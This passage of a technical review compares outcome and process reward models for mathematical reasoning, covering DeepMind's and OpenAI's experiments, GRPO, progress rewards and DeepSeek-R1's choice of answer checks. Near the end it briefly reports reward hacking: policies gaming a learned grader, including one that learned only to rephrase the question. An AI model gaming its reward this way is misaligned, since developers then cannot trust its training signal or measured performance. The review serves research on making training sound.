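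The few-shot model trained on ORM scores is the most interesting case for anyone who wants sound reasoning without collecting human solutions or step labels. It used neither, apart from the five examples in its prompt, and reached 13.8% final-answer error and 5.5% trace error. The same starting model trained directly on final answers had 12.4% trace error. Uesato and colleagues found this surprising, since the ORM only approximates whether the answer is right. A check of the answer accepts every solution that ends in the correct number, including the one about Tyrion's masks. An ORM that gives garbled solutions lower scores removes them before the policy can learn from them.

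That comparison is less secure than it looks from the averages. If we count only errors that both raters found, the model trained on final answers had a trace error of 2.1% and the one trained on ORM scores had 2.6%. The whole improvement from 12.4% to 5.5% comes from solutions in which only one rater found an error. Training on ORM scores may have made the working clearer, so fewer raters objected to it, without reducing the number of obvious mistakes.

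### Why an outcome reward model learned to judge steps

Uesato and colleagues explained the low trace errors by examining what their ORM had learned. On 913 steps from 162 solutions, its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time.

Part of this gap comes from how the steps are labeled. Suppose a five-step solution first goes wrong at step four and ends in the wrong answer. Its outcome labels are "incorrect" for all five steps, while its step labels are "correct" for the first three and "incorrect" for the last two. A grader given only the first step can't predict that step four will fail. If it predicts "correct", it agrees with the step label but not with the outcome label it was trained on.

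That can't be the full explanation, because the pattern also appeared on the last step, when the ORM had the whole solution as input. There the two labels differ only when a right answer follows from a wrong step, and the ORM's predictions again matched the step labels more often. The researchers suspect that the ORM learned to recognize steps that don't make sense, because this is easier than solving the problem internally to check the answer and usually gives the same verdict. In the imitation runs, the ORM also had the advantage of starting from a model that had already learned to write human solutions.

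Later work found that ORMs vary in how well they judge steps. In *GLoRe*, Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) trained ORMs from two smaller models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the ORMs classified 74% and 73% of steps correctly, but they were better at predicting whether the final answer was correct, at 82% and 85%. On SVAMP, an easier set of word problems, they classified 77% and 85% of steps correctly. The step labels came from a program that tried to finish each solution eight times and accepted a step if any attempt succeeded, so these figures aren't directly comparable with DeepMind's.

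Havrilla and colleagues also found that ORMs tend to give correct steps low scores when the model writing the solutions is weak. An ORM predicts whether that model will succeed, so its score depends on the model's ability. If the model usually fails at division, the ORM gives a division problem a low score before any step has gone wrong. Anyone who uses the score to judge the step will see errors that aren't there.

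A grader can also be useful for choosing solutions without being good at locating mistakes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, trained a model only on whether whole solutions were right, and derived a score for each step from it:

step score = *β* × log [ *P*(step | earlier text) under the trained model ÷ *P*(step | earlier text) under a reference model ]

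The constant *β* sets the scale. A step scores well if the training made it more probable. Using these scores to select solutions to MATH problems worked better than using several graders trained on step labels, and adding step labels to the training brought no gain. A program had generated those extra labels by checking whether a step could lead to the right answer. That makes them a kind of outcome label, so the result doesn't show what human labels would have added.

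When Fan and colleagues rebuilt this method with a newer model, it did poorly at finding errors. They tested it on ProcessBench, where a grader must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none. The rebuilt grader scored 41.5 out of 100, although it had trained on 197,000 labeled solutions. Another method that learns from outcomes scored 45.3, and a published PRM trained on OpenAI's human step labels scored 56.5.

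Fan and colleagues' own method, TIPS, did far better with outcome labels alone. The grader first checks the solution in ordinary language, then labels each step, and finally judges whether the whole solution is right. Training rewards it only if that last judgment is correct. With 3,200 labeled solutions, two versions of a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 63.8 to 77.7 and from 60.3 to 85.2. When the researchers removed the written check from the first version, the gain shrank from 13.9 points to 0.7. These results support DeepMind's suspicion that checking steps is the easiest way to predict an outcome, most strongly when the grader can write out its checks.

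### Why mathematics is a favorable case

Uesato and colleagues warned against generalizing from the ORM's behavior, because wrong steps rarely help in mathematics. The same training would teach a grader to favor bad steps in domains where they make a good result more likely.

Fan and colleagues express a related condition as an inequality. Let *Z* be the grader's written check, *Y* the true step labels, *D* the true outcome, and *R* what the grader has extracted from the solution before it starts to write. Then

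*I*(*Z*; *Y* | *R*) ≥ *H*(*D* | *R*) − *H*(error) − *H*(*D* | *Y*, *R*)

The left side is the information the written check carries about which steps are right. On the right, the first term is how uncertain the outcome is at a glance, and the second is the uncertainty that corresponds to the grader's error rate. The last term is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know which steps are correct. The inequality guarantees less as this term grows, but in mathematics it is close to zero because correct steps almost guarantee a correct answer.

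Their experiments fit this account. On tasks in which a model uses tools over several turns, graders given the same training located only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points more of the first errors. Models often fail such tasks by never taking a necessary action, which leaves no wrong step to find. Even in mathematics, one model without much practice at written reasoning became steadily better at judging outcomes, while its ability to find wrong steps peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues think it had found a shortcut for judging outcomes.

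Together with DeepMind's results, this indicates that the ORM's success at judging steps depends on the task and the grader. That success gives little reason to expect outcome supervision to produce good conduct where misconduct is rewarded.

### Declining to answer

Low trace error also had a practical benefit. Uesato and colleagues let a model abstain whenever the reward model's score for the selected solution fell below a threshold. Withholding 30% of the answers cut final-answer error on the rest from 14.1% to 2.7%, and withholding half cut it to 1.5%.

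The 2.7% belongs to the imitation policy with PRM selection and no reinforcement learning, though the paper's summary mentions it directly after the best model's 12.7%, as if abstaining had improved that model. This policy would get 141 of 1,000 problems wrong if it answered them all. Withholding 300 answers avoids about 122 of those errors but also holds back about 178 correct answers.

With either reward model, abstaining on 30% of problems cut the imitation policy's error about fivefold, compared with about threefold for the few-shot policy trained on final answers. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that a reward model's confidence is more reliable when the steps are usually sound, because a bad step is then a reliable sign of a bad answer. If they are right, sound steps make a system's errors easier to catch, which matters more for safety than a small change in accuracy.

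### Which method needed less data?

In OpenAI's 2023 paper, Lightman and colleagues write that process and outcome supervision led to similar final-answer error in DeepMind's experiment, and that process supervision "achieved those results with less data". That is hard to reconcile with the DeepMind abstract, in which outcome supervision reached similar error rates "with less label supervision".

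The abstract is right by the measure that Uesato and colleagues used. Training on final answers required one to four tokens of human-provided text per problem, while imitation required hundreds. The PRM also required nearly 10,000 step labels.

OpenAI's version has some basis in the number of solutions each reward model trained on. The PRM trained on 1,560 solutions with step labels, while the ORM trained on up to about 683,000, from 96 attempts at each of 7,118 problems. But a program labeled all of the ORM's solutions using answers already in the dataset, and the PRM started as a copy of the ORM, so it benefited from both sets of solutions.

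The discrepancy matters because Lightman and colleagues used their reading of the experiment to explain why DeepMind had seen no gain in accuracy. They argued that a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and that with more step labels the PRM would have outperformed the outcome-supervised model. That may be true, but DeepMind's experiment can't confirm it, since none of its reward models learned from step labels alone and the team never varied the number of labels.

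## The 2023 competition-math experiment: more right answers

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had about 80 times as many step labels as the DeepMind team and used much harder problems. Their process reward model selected a right answer for 78.2% of the test problems, compared with 72.4% for their outcome reward model. Because the two models were trained on very different data, the researchers also ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed, and step labels again gave better results. This is good evidence that training on step labels produces a better selector of competition-math solutions. Unlike DeepMind, OpenAI did not count the wrong steps in solutions that reached right answers.

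### The large-scale comparison

Every large model in the study started as the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained only to predict the next token. One of them, the generator, wrote 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 MATH problems held back for testing. Each reward model chose one solution per problem, and a program checked the chosen solution's final answer.

| Method of selection | Problems solved | Number out of 500 |
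|---|---|---|
| PRM | 78.2% | 391 |
| ORM | 72.4% | 362 |
| Majority vote | 69.6% | 348 |

The alignment tax here is 72.4 − 78.2 = −5.8 percentage points, or 29 problems. If the two results were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 2.7 points, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. The actual standard error is probably smaller, because both graders chose from the same solutions to the same problems. The 14-problem gap between the ORM and majority voting is much weaker evidence of a difference.

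The PRM did best at every number of solutions that Lightman and colleagues tried, and its lead grew with the number. A larger pool is more likely to contain a right solution to a hard problem, but also a convincing wrong one, so only an accurate grader gets the full benefit. In one trigonometry problem, which the researchers picked to show the PRM at its best, only 0.1% of the generator's attempts, or roughly two in 1,860, were right. That was too few to win a majority vote, but the PRM ranked a right solution first.

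Weighting votes by the PRM's scores did not noticeably improve results. The team also sorted the test problems into five groups by how often the generator solved them, and the PRM did best in every group. Extra solutions helped most on the hardest problems, while on the easiest the ORM became slightly less accurate as the number of solutions grew.

GPT-4 may have been trained on some of the test problems, since people discuss MATH problems online. The researchers removed the matches they could find from their mathematical training text but could not rule out rephrased versions. They argued that a leak would have raised all three results about equally, so the comparison would still be valid. The accuracy is no longer remarkable, as the top score on Vals AI's *MATH 500*, a public ranking of models on a sample of 500 MATH problems, was 96.4% in January 2026. New models are no longer added to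 the ranking.

### Turning step scores into one score

Lightman and colleagues multiplied a solution's step scores to get its overall score. Because labeling usually stopped at the first wrong step, the PRM learned to score each step mostly from solutions that were right up to that point. Each score therefore estimates a conditional probability, and multiplying them gives the probability that the whole solution is right:

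P(all *n* steps right) = P(step 1 right) × P(step 2 right, given step 1 right) × … × P(step *n* right, given all earlier steps right)

The alternative was to judge a solution by its weakest step. The two rules can disagree, as these invented scores show.

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, four steps | 0.99, 0.99, 0.80, 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| B, twelve steps | 0.97 each | 0.69 | 0.97 |

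Multiplying the step scores selects A, although one of its steps is doubtful, because twelve small doubts about B lower its score more than one larger doubt lowers A's. Taking the minimum step score selects B.

The team had a second choice to make, because labelers could mark a step as neutral, for example when it was valid but unhelpful. If the PRM gives a step a 60% chance of being positive, 35% of being neutral and 5% of being negative, the step scores 0.95 when neutral counts as right and 0.60 when it counts as wrong. Lightman and colleagues reported all four combinations:

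| | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as right | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as wrong | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The highest and lowest results differ by four problems. These results come from the test problems, so if the team used them to choose the rule, the 78.2% slightly overstates the PRM's accuracy. The choice of rule can't explain the PRM's lead, though, because even the lowest result is five percentage points above the ORM's.

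Averaging the step scores would fit the task less well in principle. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a 100-step process in which each step is right 99% of the time. On average, 99 steps are right, but the chance of getting all 100 right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In practice, *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found only marginal differences between using the minimum, the average, the product and the last step's score.

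However, the best way to combine step scores can depend on how the training steps were labeled. Some developers label a step by how often a model reaches the right answer from there, a method called Monte Carlo estimation. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that PRMs trained this way selected solutions better using only the last step's score. Each step score predicts whether the solution will reach the right answer, so multiplying the scores counts the same doubt repeatedly. For PRMs trained on human labels, the product and the minimum of the step scores worked better.

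### Two training sets that don't match

The 5.8-point gap is between the best graders OpenAI could build from each kind of feedback, and their training data was very different. The PRM learned from about 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, roughly six per problem. Most were what Lightman and colleagues call convincing wrong-answer solutions, which had wrong final answers but scored highly with the PRM at the time. The team sought these out because the PRM had to be wrong about at least one step in each. Only 14.2% of the labeled solutions ended in a right answer.

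The ORM learned from 100 solutions per problem, drawn at random from the generator. Its training set was more than ten times as large as the PRM's and shared no solutions with it. Training the ORM on the PRM's solutions would not have made the comparison fairer, because so few of them had right answers. The researchers tried mixing those solutions with random ones, but this did not improve the ORM.

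The mismatch may not matter to a developer choosing a grader, because each result represents a serious attempt to do well with one kind of feedback. But it makes the result harder to explain. The PRM may have done better because its labels showed where the mistakes were, because it was trained on convincing errors, or because human labelers reject correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, which a program accepts.

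The PRM's training data also depended on the answer key, which the team needed to find solutions with wrong answers. The PRM's lead therefore came from using step labels and outcome checks together. Where no program can check answers, a developer would have to find informative mistakes another way.

### Changing only the labels

Using human labels to separate these explanations would have cost too much, so Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM instead. They had it grade solutions from a much smaller generator, then trained small reward models on those grades. The small models were similar in design to GPT-4 but were pretrained with about 200 times less compute.

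The researchers turned the large PRM's probabilities into labels by counting a step as wrong if its predicted chance of being wrong was above 20%. They call this threshold arbitrary, but they set it low because the large PRM slightly overestimated the chance that a step was correct.

They trained three series of graders on the same solutions, using from 1 to 200 per problem. The minibus solution from the start of this reference has a wrong sum in its second step but a right answer. If the large PRM noticed the wrong sum, this solution would receive a different label in each series.

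| Training labels | What they record | Labels for the minibus solution |
|---|---|---|
| Step labels from the large PRM | Whether each step is right, up to the first wrong one | Right, wrong, then no more labels |
| Whole-solution labels from the large PRM | Whether every step is right | Wrong |
| Final-answer labels | Whether the answer matches the key | Right |

The graders then selected from many solutions per problem, sometimes 500 or more. Graders trained on step labels selected clearly better solutions than those trained on either kind of outcome label, whatever the amount of training data. Among the best graders from each series, the one trained on the large PRM's whole-solution labels also did noticeably better than the one trained on final-answer labels.

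The step labels and whole-solution labels come from the same judge with the same cutoff, but only the step labels show where the first mistake is. The gap in results between them therefore isolates the value of knowing that location.

The gap between whole-solution labels and final-answer labels reflects how accepting bad reasoning that led to a right answer made the grader worse at finding right answers. An ORM trained on final answers learns to give high scores to solutions like the minibus one. The large PRM would mark many of these as wrong, although it also misses some mistakes and rejects some sound steps. Whole-solution labels still did better, so the benefit of catching lucky answers outweighed the harm from those errors.

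Lightman and colleagues considered whole-solution labels the more relevant baseline, but encouraged readers to draw their own conclusions. They suspected that MATH overstates the problem of right answers reached by wrong steps. Their preferred baseline is better for testing whether it matters to label where an error occurs. But its labels come from a model trained on hundreds of thousands of human step labels, and a developer who avoided process supervision wouldn't have such a model. That developer would check final answers to math problems, and the alignment tax is more negative when process supervision is compared with this cheaper method.

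Whole-solution labels are a more realistic alternative for tasks without an answer key. A person judging a proof has to read until the first mistake to know that the proof fails, and can then record where the mistake is with almost no extra work. Lightman and colleagues expected the two kinds of labeling to take about the same human effort in these tasks. If so, the large development tax of process supervision in mathematics exists mainly because final answers are so easy to check.

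The simulation may have favored step labels because the judge was itself a PRM. A small PRM was therefore trained to imitate a model of its own kind, and more detailed labels passed on more of what that model had learned. The test was independent of the judge, however, because a program graded the selected solutions by their final answers.

### Why the location of a mistake helps

One solution in the data that Lightman and colleagues released illustrates their credit-assignment explanation. The generator is computing the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, and in the third of its 16 lines it writes 200,000 as 2⁹ × 5⁴ instead of 2⁶ × 5⁵. The other lines are correct or follow from that error, and the final answer is 320,000 instead of 40,000. An outcome label marks the whole solution as wrong, while the step labels show that the error is in the third line.

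An outcome label carries at most 1 bit of information. Step labels for a ten-step solution can place the first mistake at any of the ten steps or show that there is none. That gives eleven possible results, so the labels carry at most log₂ 11 bits, or about 3.5.

How close each label comes to its maximum depends on how often the generator succeeds. Let *q* be its chance of success, and suppose that a failed solution is equally likely to go wrong first at any step. Ignoring right answers reached by wrong steps, the average information per solution is

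- outcome label: *H*(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂ (1 − *q*)
- step labels: *H*(*q*) + (1 − *q*) log₂ 10

| Generator's success rate | Outcome label | Step labels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 bits | 3.44 bits | 12 |
| 50% | 1.00 bits | 2.66 bits | 2.7 |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.80 bits | 1.7 |

Step labels have the largest advantage on hard problems but keep some of it on easy ones, which fits the PRM's lead in all five difficulty groups. The advantage is also smaller when solutions are shorter. With four steps and a 50% success rate, step labels carry twice as much information as an outcome label, so their advantage was probably smaller on GSM8K. These ratios don't predict gains in accuracy, since some of the extra information may not help a grader rank solutions.

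Theorists disagree about whether learning from outcomes is fundamentally harder. Emadi models a solution as a chain of steps and shows that the information a final result carries about an earlier step shrinks as *η*^(*H* − *t*), where *η* is the fraction of the signal that survives each step, *H* is the length of the chain, and *t* is the position of the earlier step. If 85% survives each step, about 20% is left after ten steps and 0.03% after fifty. On these assumptions, final answers would be an inefficient way to learn about ten-step solutions and nearly useless for the early steps of very long ones.

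Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) reached a conclusion more favorable to outcome supervision in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* They proved that reinforcement learning from stored examples can use total rewards instead of step rewards, with a data requirement that grows only polynomially with the number of steps. Their error bound is proportional to *H*^(3/2) ÷ √*n*, where *H* is the number of steps and *n* is the number of examples, so doubling the number of steps requires at most eight times as much data for the same guarantee. They suggest that any gap between outcome and process supervision in experiments probably comes from limitations of the algorithms.

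The proof requires examples that adequately cover the situations and actions the trained policy will encounter. Emadi argues that examples of long reasoning don't meet this requirement, because the relevant measure of coverage worsens exponentially with length. Jia and colleagues also treat the total reward as a sum of step rewards, but one wrong step can invalidate a whole proof. Neither theory establishes why OpenAI's PRM won. The small-scale experiment is more direct evidence. It shows that, with 2023 training methods, knowing the location of the first mistake helped.

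### Choosing which solutions to label

The search for convincing wrong answers is a form of active learning, in which researchers select the examples that should teach a model most. Lightman and colleagues tested its value in the small-scale setting. They trained a selector model on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more for each. Of the solutions they chose for training, 80% were the most convincing ones with wrong answers, and 20% were the most convincing of the rest. The large PRM labeled the chosen solutions.

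The researchers compared the slopes of lines fitted to the results with and without selection, and estimated that active learning used data about 2.6 times as efficiently, so 100 selected solutions would be as useful as about 260 random ones. This figure is rough because the graph has a logarithmic scale for the amount of data, and lines with different slopes on such a graph imply an efficiency gain that changes as the data grows. The result for the largest selected set, with 200 solutions per problem, also fell slightly below its fitted line. The researchers thought this was because selecting a fifth of the available pool had left too little variety.

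It is uncertain how far the estimate applies to human labels. While collecting them, OpenAI retrained its PRM between rounds and used the latest version to pick the next solutions. Similar retraining in the simulation was unstable for reasons the team could not diagnose, and the resulting graders were no better. Testing the procedure with people would have been too expensive. If the factor of 2.6 did apply to human labels, OpenAI would have needed about two million labels on randomly chosen solutions to match the 800,000 it collected.

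### New exam questions and other subjects

Lightman and colleagues tested the large reward models on questions that GPT-4 could not have seen, because they were released after OpenAI had assembled the model's initial training data. The questions came from Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and two contests from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). Each method chose from 100 solutions per question.

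| Exam | Questions | ORM | PRM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The paper's text gives the number of questions as 224, which is probably a misprint. The question counts in the table's rows add up to 234, and weighting the PRM's results by those counts gives the published 72.9%.

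The PRM's lead over the ORM was 9.1 points, more than on MATH, and it extended to chemistry and physics. The lead was this large partly because the ORM did badly. It scored below majority voting on all three AP exams and beat voting overall only because of the AMC questions. On the 150 AP questions combined, the PRM solved 84%, majority voting about 77% and the ORM about 72%. Voting was the best alternative on those questions, so the alignment tax was about −7 points, rather than the −12 obtained by comparing the PRM with the ORM.

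Lee and colleagues later made the comparison more equal by starting both kinds of grader from the same language models. On mathematics, with OpenAI's human labels, the PRM was again better than the ORM at choosing from 16 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. The smaller of their two ORMs did worse than majority voting.

But the ORM and the PRM performed about equally when Lee and colleagues trained and tested them on multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects, including law and health. They blame noisy labels and long solutions. A language model had labeled the steps in these subjects, and when the researchers deliberately corrupted some of the human labels for mathematics, their PRM deteriorated sharply. Length matters because each step score contains some error, which accumulates as more scores are combined. Under their assumptions, the expected squared error in the logarithm of a PRM's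 overall score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, whereas an ORM's has a limit that doesn't depend on length. PRMs also tend to reject solutions that correct an earlier mistake.

This comparison changed both the subject and the source of the labels, so it doesn't show that careful human labels would fail in law or medicine. It does support OpenAI's decision to claim a negative alignment tax only for mathematics.

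### Reconciling the result with DeepMind's

Lightman and colleagues attributed DeepMind's near-tie to having too few step labels. They based this explanation on the small-scale experiment, in which a grader trained on a few solutions with step labels performed about as well as one trained on many solutions with outcome labels.

OpenAI's study also used a stronger model and harder problems than DeepMind's. The stronger model probably doesn't explain the different results, because step labels also helped graders far weaker than GPT-4 in the small-scale experiment. The harder problems still could, since that experiment used only MATH for training and testing. Running the same comparison on GSM8K would have shown whether plentiful step labels also help with short, easy solutions. Lee and colleagues provide some evidence that they do, because their PRM outperformed their ORM on GSM8K, though both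 had trained on MATH solutions.

### What selection accuracy measures

Selection accuracy is a poor guide to how well a grader checks steps. Zhang and colleagues trained versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model on step labels from three sources. They measured how well each version chose among eight solutions, averaged over seven problem sets, and how well it found the first wrong step on ProcessBench.

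| Source of the step labels | Right answers, best of 8 | Score for finding wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimation | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model's judgment | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (OpenAI's labels) | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the graders in opposite orders. The three graders differed little in selection accuracy, and none matched majority voting's 66.2%. But the grader trained on OpenAI's labels was by far the best at finding mistakes, which selection accuracy did not show. Zhang and colleagues explain that a good PRM may reject a solution with a right answer because its reasoning is flawed, and best-of-*N* accuracy does not reward this.

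OpenAI's 78.2% may therefore understate how well its PRM checked reasoning, or overstate it by counting solutions with faulty steps. The PRM selected right answers to 391 problems and the ORM to 362. People could have read those solutions to measure each grader's trace error, but Lightman and colleagues did not report one. They also did not test whether readers found the PRM's selections easier to follow, or how training on its scores would change the generator.

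## Whether the accuracy gain held in later training

OpenAI's 2023 gain came from choosing among finished solutions. When later researchers used step scores to train the generator, results were mixed. Several small models gained five to ten percentage points over training on final answers alone. But none of those gains came from human labels on the steps of model-written solutions, the kind of feedback OpenAI's safety argument relied on. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing a much stronger model and dropped them.

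Step scores have a stronger alternative in training than in choosing among finished solutions. A system answering a new problem has no answer key, so in 2023 the alternatives to a PRM were majority voting and an ORM, which can score a solution incorrectly. During training, the developer has the key, so a program can check every attempt against it, and a solution's fluency doesn't affect the result. Researchers call training on these checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

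### How an answer or a step becomes a training signal

Many of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and each solution *i* gets a reward *r*ᵢ. Every token of that solution then receives the same advantage:

advantage = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

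Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each token in a right solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each token in a wrong one gets −0.58. Good opening steps in the wrong solutions therefore become less likely, along with the mistakes that follow them, while the wrong sum in the minibus solution becomes more likely because the final answer was right. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

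Step scores could fix each of these faults. In the process version of GRPO, a PRM gives a reward at the end of each step. In practice, the benefit was small at first. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) cites *DeepSeekMath* as evidence that PRMs trained on automatic labels had improved on ORMs by only 1–2%.

### An early test with human labels

In *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*, Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment OpenAI had left out, on a far smaller scale. Their generator had 1.3 billion parameters, and their two reward models had 300 million each. They trained both reward models on OpenAI's human step labels. The ORM predicted whether a solution contained any wrong step, rather than whether its answer was right, so it resembled OpenAI's whole-solution baseline more than an ordinary ORM.

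Reinforcement learning with the best PRM variant raised GSM8K accuracy by 33% relative to the starting model, but every PRM variant lowered MATH accuracy. The ORM raised MATH accuracy by about 18% but lowered GSM8K accuracy. These percentages are relative to the accuracy of a weak model. Even if it had solved 10% of the roughly 500 MATH test questions before training, an 18% gain would have been nine more questions.

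The setup also discarded the location of the mistake, which OpenAI had found useful. Pan and colleagues combined the PRM's scores into one number and gave it to the policy at the last token. The rule that worked best on GSM8K took only the highest step score, so one good step could earn a poor solution a high reward. Using the average or lowest score instead caused large drops in accuracy.

DeepMind's 2022 experiment had kept the steps separate, but training on a PRM gave about as many right answers as training on an ORM. Neither study found a consistent gain from using human step labels in training, but they don't rule one out, because DeepMind had few labels and Pan's team had a very weak generator.

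### Rewarding progress instead of correctness

Setlur and colleagues thought that step rewards had been measuring the wrong thing. OpenAI's labelers judged whether a step was correct. Setlur's team wanted to reward progress, meaning the change in the chance of reaching the right answer. With *Q*ₕ for the chance of success after step *h*:

progress of step *h* = *Q*ₕ − *Q*ₕ₋₁

They estimate this chance by letting a second model, called the prover, finish the solution many times and checking its answers. A reward model learns to predict the result. In training, each step is then worth

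the policy's own chance of success after the step + *α* × the prover's progress

where *α* sets the weight of the second term.

If the policy serves as its own prover, the update is the same as with outcome rewards alone. A good step also barely changes the success rate of a very weak prover, which fails with or without it, or a very strong one, which succeeds either way. One way to build a stronger prover is to give the policy *K* attempts and count a success if any of them is right, which raises a success rate of *q* to 1 − (1 − *q*)^*K*. With *K* = 4, a step that raises the policy's own success rate from 10% to 30% raises this prover's from about 34% to 76%.

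| Prover | Chance before the step | Chance after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy, one attempt | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Best of 4 attempts | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Best of 32 attempts | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

In the team's search experiments, a best-of-4 prover did better than either best-of-2 or best-of-32.

Setlur's team used reinforcement learning to train models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH problems. For both models, adding progress rewards raised test accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards alone and made training about six times as fast. The trained 2-billion-parameter model also solved more of the hard problems that the original model failed in 256 attempts. The team attributes this to exploration: a promising step receives a reward even when the rest of the solution fails, so the policy keeps trying it.

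Jia and colleagues proved that rewarding progress leaves the best policy unchanged. When we add up the progress over a written solution of *n* steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

(*Q*₁ − *Q*₀) + (*Q*₂ − *Q*₁) + … + (*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₙ₋₁) = *Q*ₙ − *Q*₀

Progress rewards measure how much each step changes the chance of success, *Q*, so they add up to *Q*ₙ − *Q*₀. *Q*ₙ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the problem fixes *Q*₀, so the total depends only on the answer. Progress rewards can therefore speed up learning without changing its goal. Rewarding the chance of success itself can change the goal, because *Q*₁ + … + *Q*ₙ grows with every extra step from which success is likely. Jia's team constructed a case in which the policy that maximizes this sum falls short of the best one by at least a third of the maximum reward. In practice, Setlur's team found that policies trained on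 a strong prover's chance of success learned only to rephrase the question.

The same cancellation shows why this gain is not a negative alignment tax. Progress depends only on final answers, and no person approves any step. Setlur and colleagues expect that a policy may sometimes need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find the answer, and their method rewards such a step if it helps the prover. Progress rewards are a better way of training on outcomes, and OpenAI's safety argument doesn't apply to them because it relied on human endorsement.

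### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

Three months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported a large accuracy gain without grading the content of a model's reasoning. DeepSeek trained the model, R1-Zero, from a pretrained base without first showing it human solutions. A program gave one reward for a right answer and another for putting the reasoning between the required markers. During training, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

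R1-Zero also solved 95.9% of the 500 MATH problems that OpenAI had used for testing, with a single attempt at each. OpenAI's PRM had reached 78.2% by choosing from 1,860 attempts per problem. The underlying models differ too much for a fair comparison of the two kinds of feedback, but R1-Zero's result shows that a model could become very good at these problems without step labels.

DeepSeek lists PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. A single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Deciding whether an intermediate step is correct is also hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labeling doesn't scale. Finally, DeepSeek considers reward hacking inevitable once a learned PRM supplies the reward, and retraining the PRM to counter it takes more resources.

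The first two reasons are more serious for reasoning models' solutions than for those OpenAI labeled in 2023. R1-Zero learned to stop partway, write "Wait" and reconsider its work, so a labeler would have to decide whether an abandoned attempt is a wrong step or a useful one. DeepSeek also suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns might limit what a model could discover, which is nearly the opposite of OpenAI's hope that models would follow a process people endorse.

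This is still weak evidence about accuracy, because the report gives no score for a model trained with a PRM and DeepSeek cautions that its failures don't prove the approach unworkable. DeepSeek also worried about reward hacking with learned outcome models, so it excluded them from reasoning tasks too. Its choice was more between an exact check and a learned grader than between grading outcomes and grading reasoning steps. Where no exact check existed, as with helpfulness, DeepSeek did use learned reward models, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps in the final stage.

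Other published training methods have moved in the same direction. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), DeepSeek's 2024 math model trained on an ORM, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math combined an ORM with rule-based rewards. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati write in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that most training of this kind rewards only the correctness of the outcome. Tu, Li and Wen also describe this as the prevailing approach in *H2R* (2026), and they cite research in which PRMs did not consistently outperform ORMs on strong models that had already been through reinforcement learning. Companies that keep their methods secret may do something different.

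### How much data each kind of feedback needs

The success of answer checks fits the theorem of Jia and colleagues that total rewards can replace step rewards when a model learns from stored solutions. Half of the solutions go to fitting a function that assigns a reward to each step, so that the step rewards add up to the known totals. That function then labels the steps of the other half, and any algorithm that needs step rewards can train on the result. With high probability, the error in estimating how good a policy is stays below a constant times

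*H*^(3/2) × √(*C* × log(|*R*| ÷ *δ*) ÷ *n*)

where *H* is the number of steps, *n* the number of stored solutions, |*R*| the number of candidate reward functions and *δ* the chance that the guarantee fails. Most of the difficulty is in *C*, which measures how well the stored solutions cover what the new policy does. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes some step in some situation and how often the stored solutions do.

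In a task with 20 choices between two options, the stored examples might be generated by choosing at random, while the new policy always takes the first option. The new policy then produces the sequence of all first options 2²⁰, or about a million, times as often as it appears in the examples, but takes the first option at each choice only twice as often. Jia's team proved that the smaller ratio is enough for learning from outcomes, as it is for learning from steps. Researchers had generally assumed that learning from outcomes depended on the larger ratio.

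This works if the situation at choice 20 is the same whatever came before. But for a language model, the situation is everything it has written so far. Only one example in 2¹⁹ reaches the last choice with the same text as the new policy, so the ratio there is about a million again. Jia's team acknowledges this for a common training method in which each token counts as an action. The theorem still holds, but it then requires an impractical amount of data under either kind of feedback.

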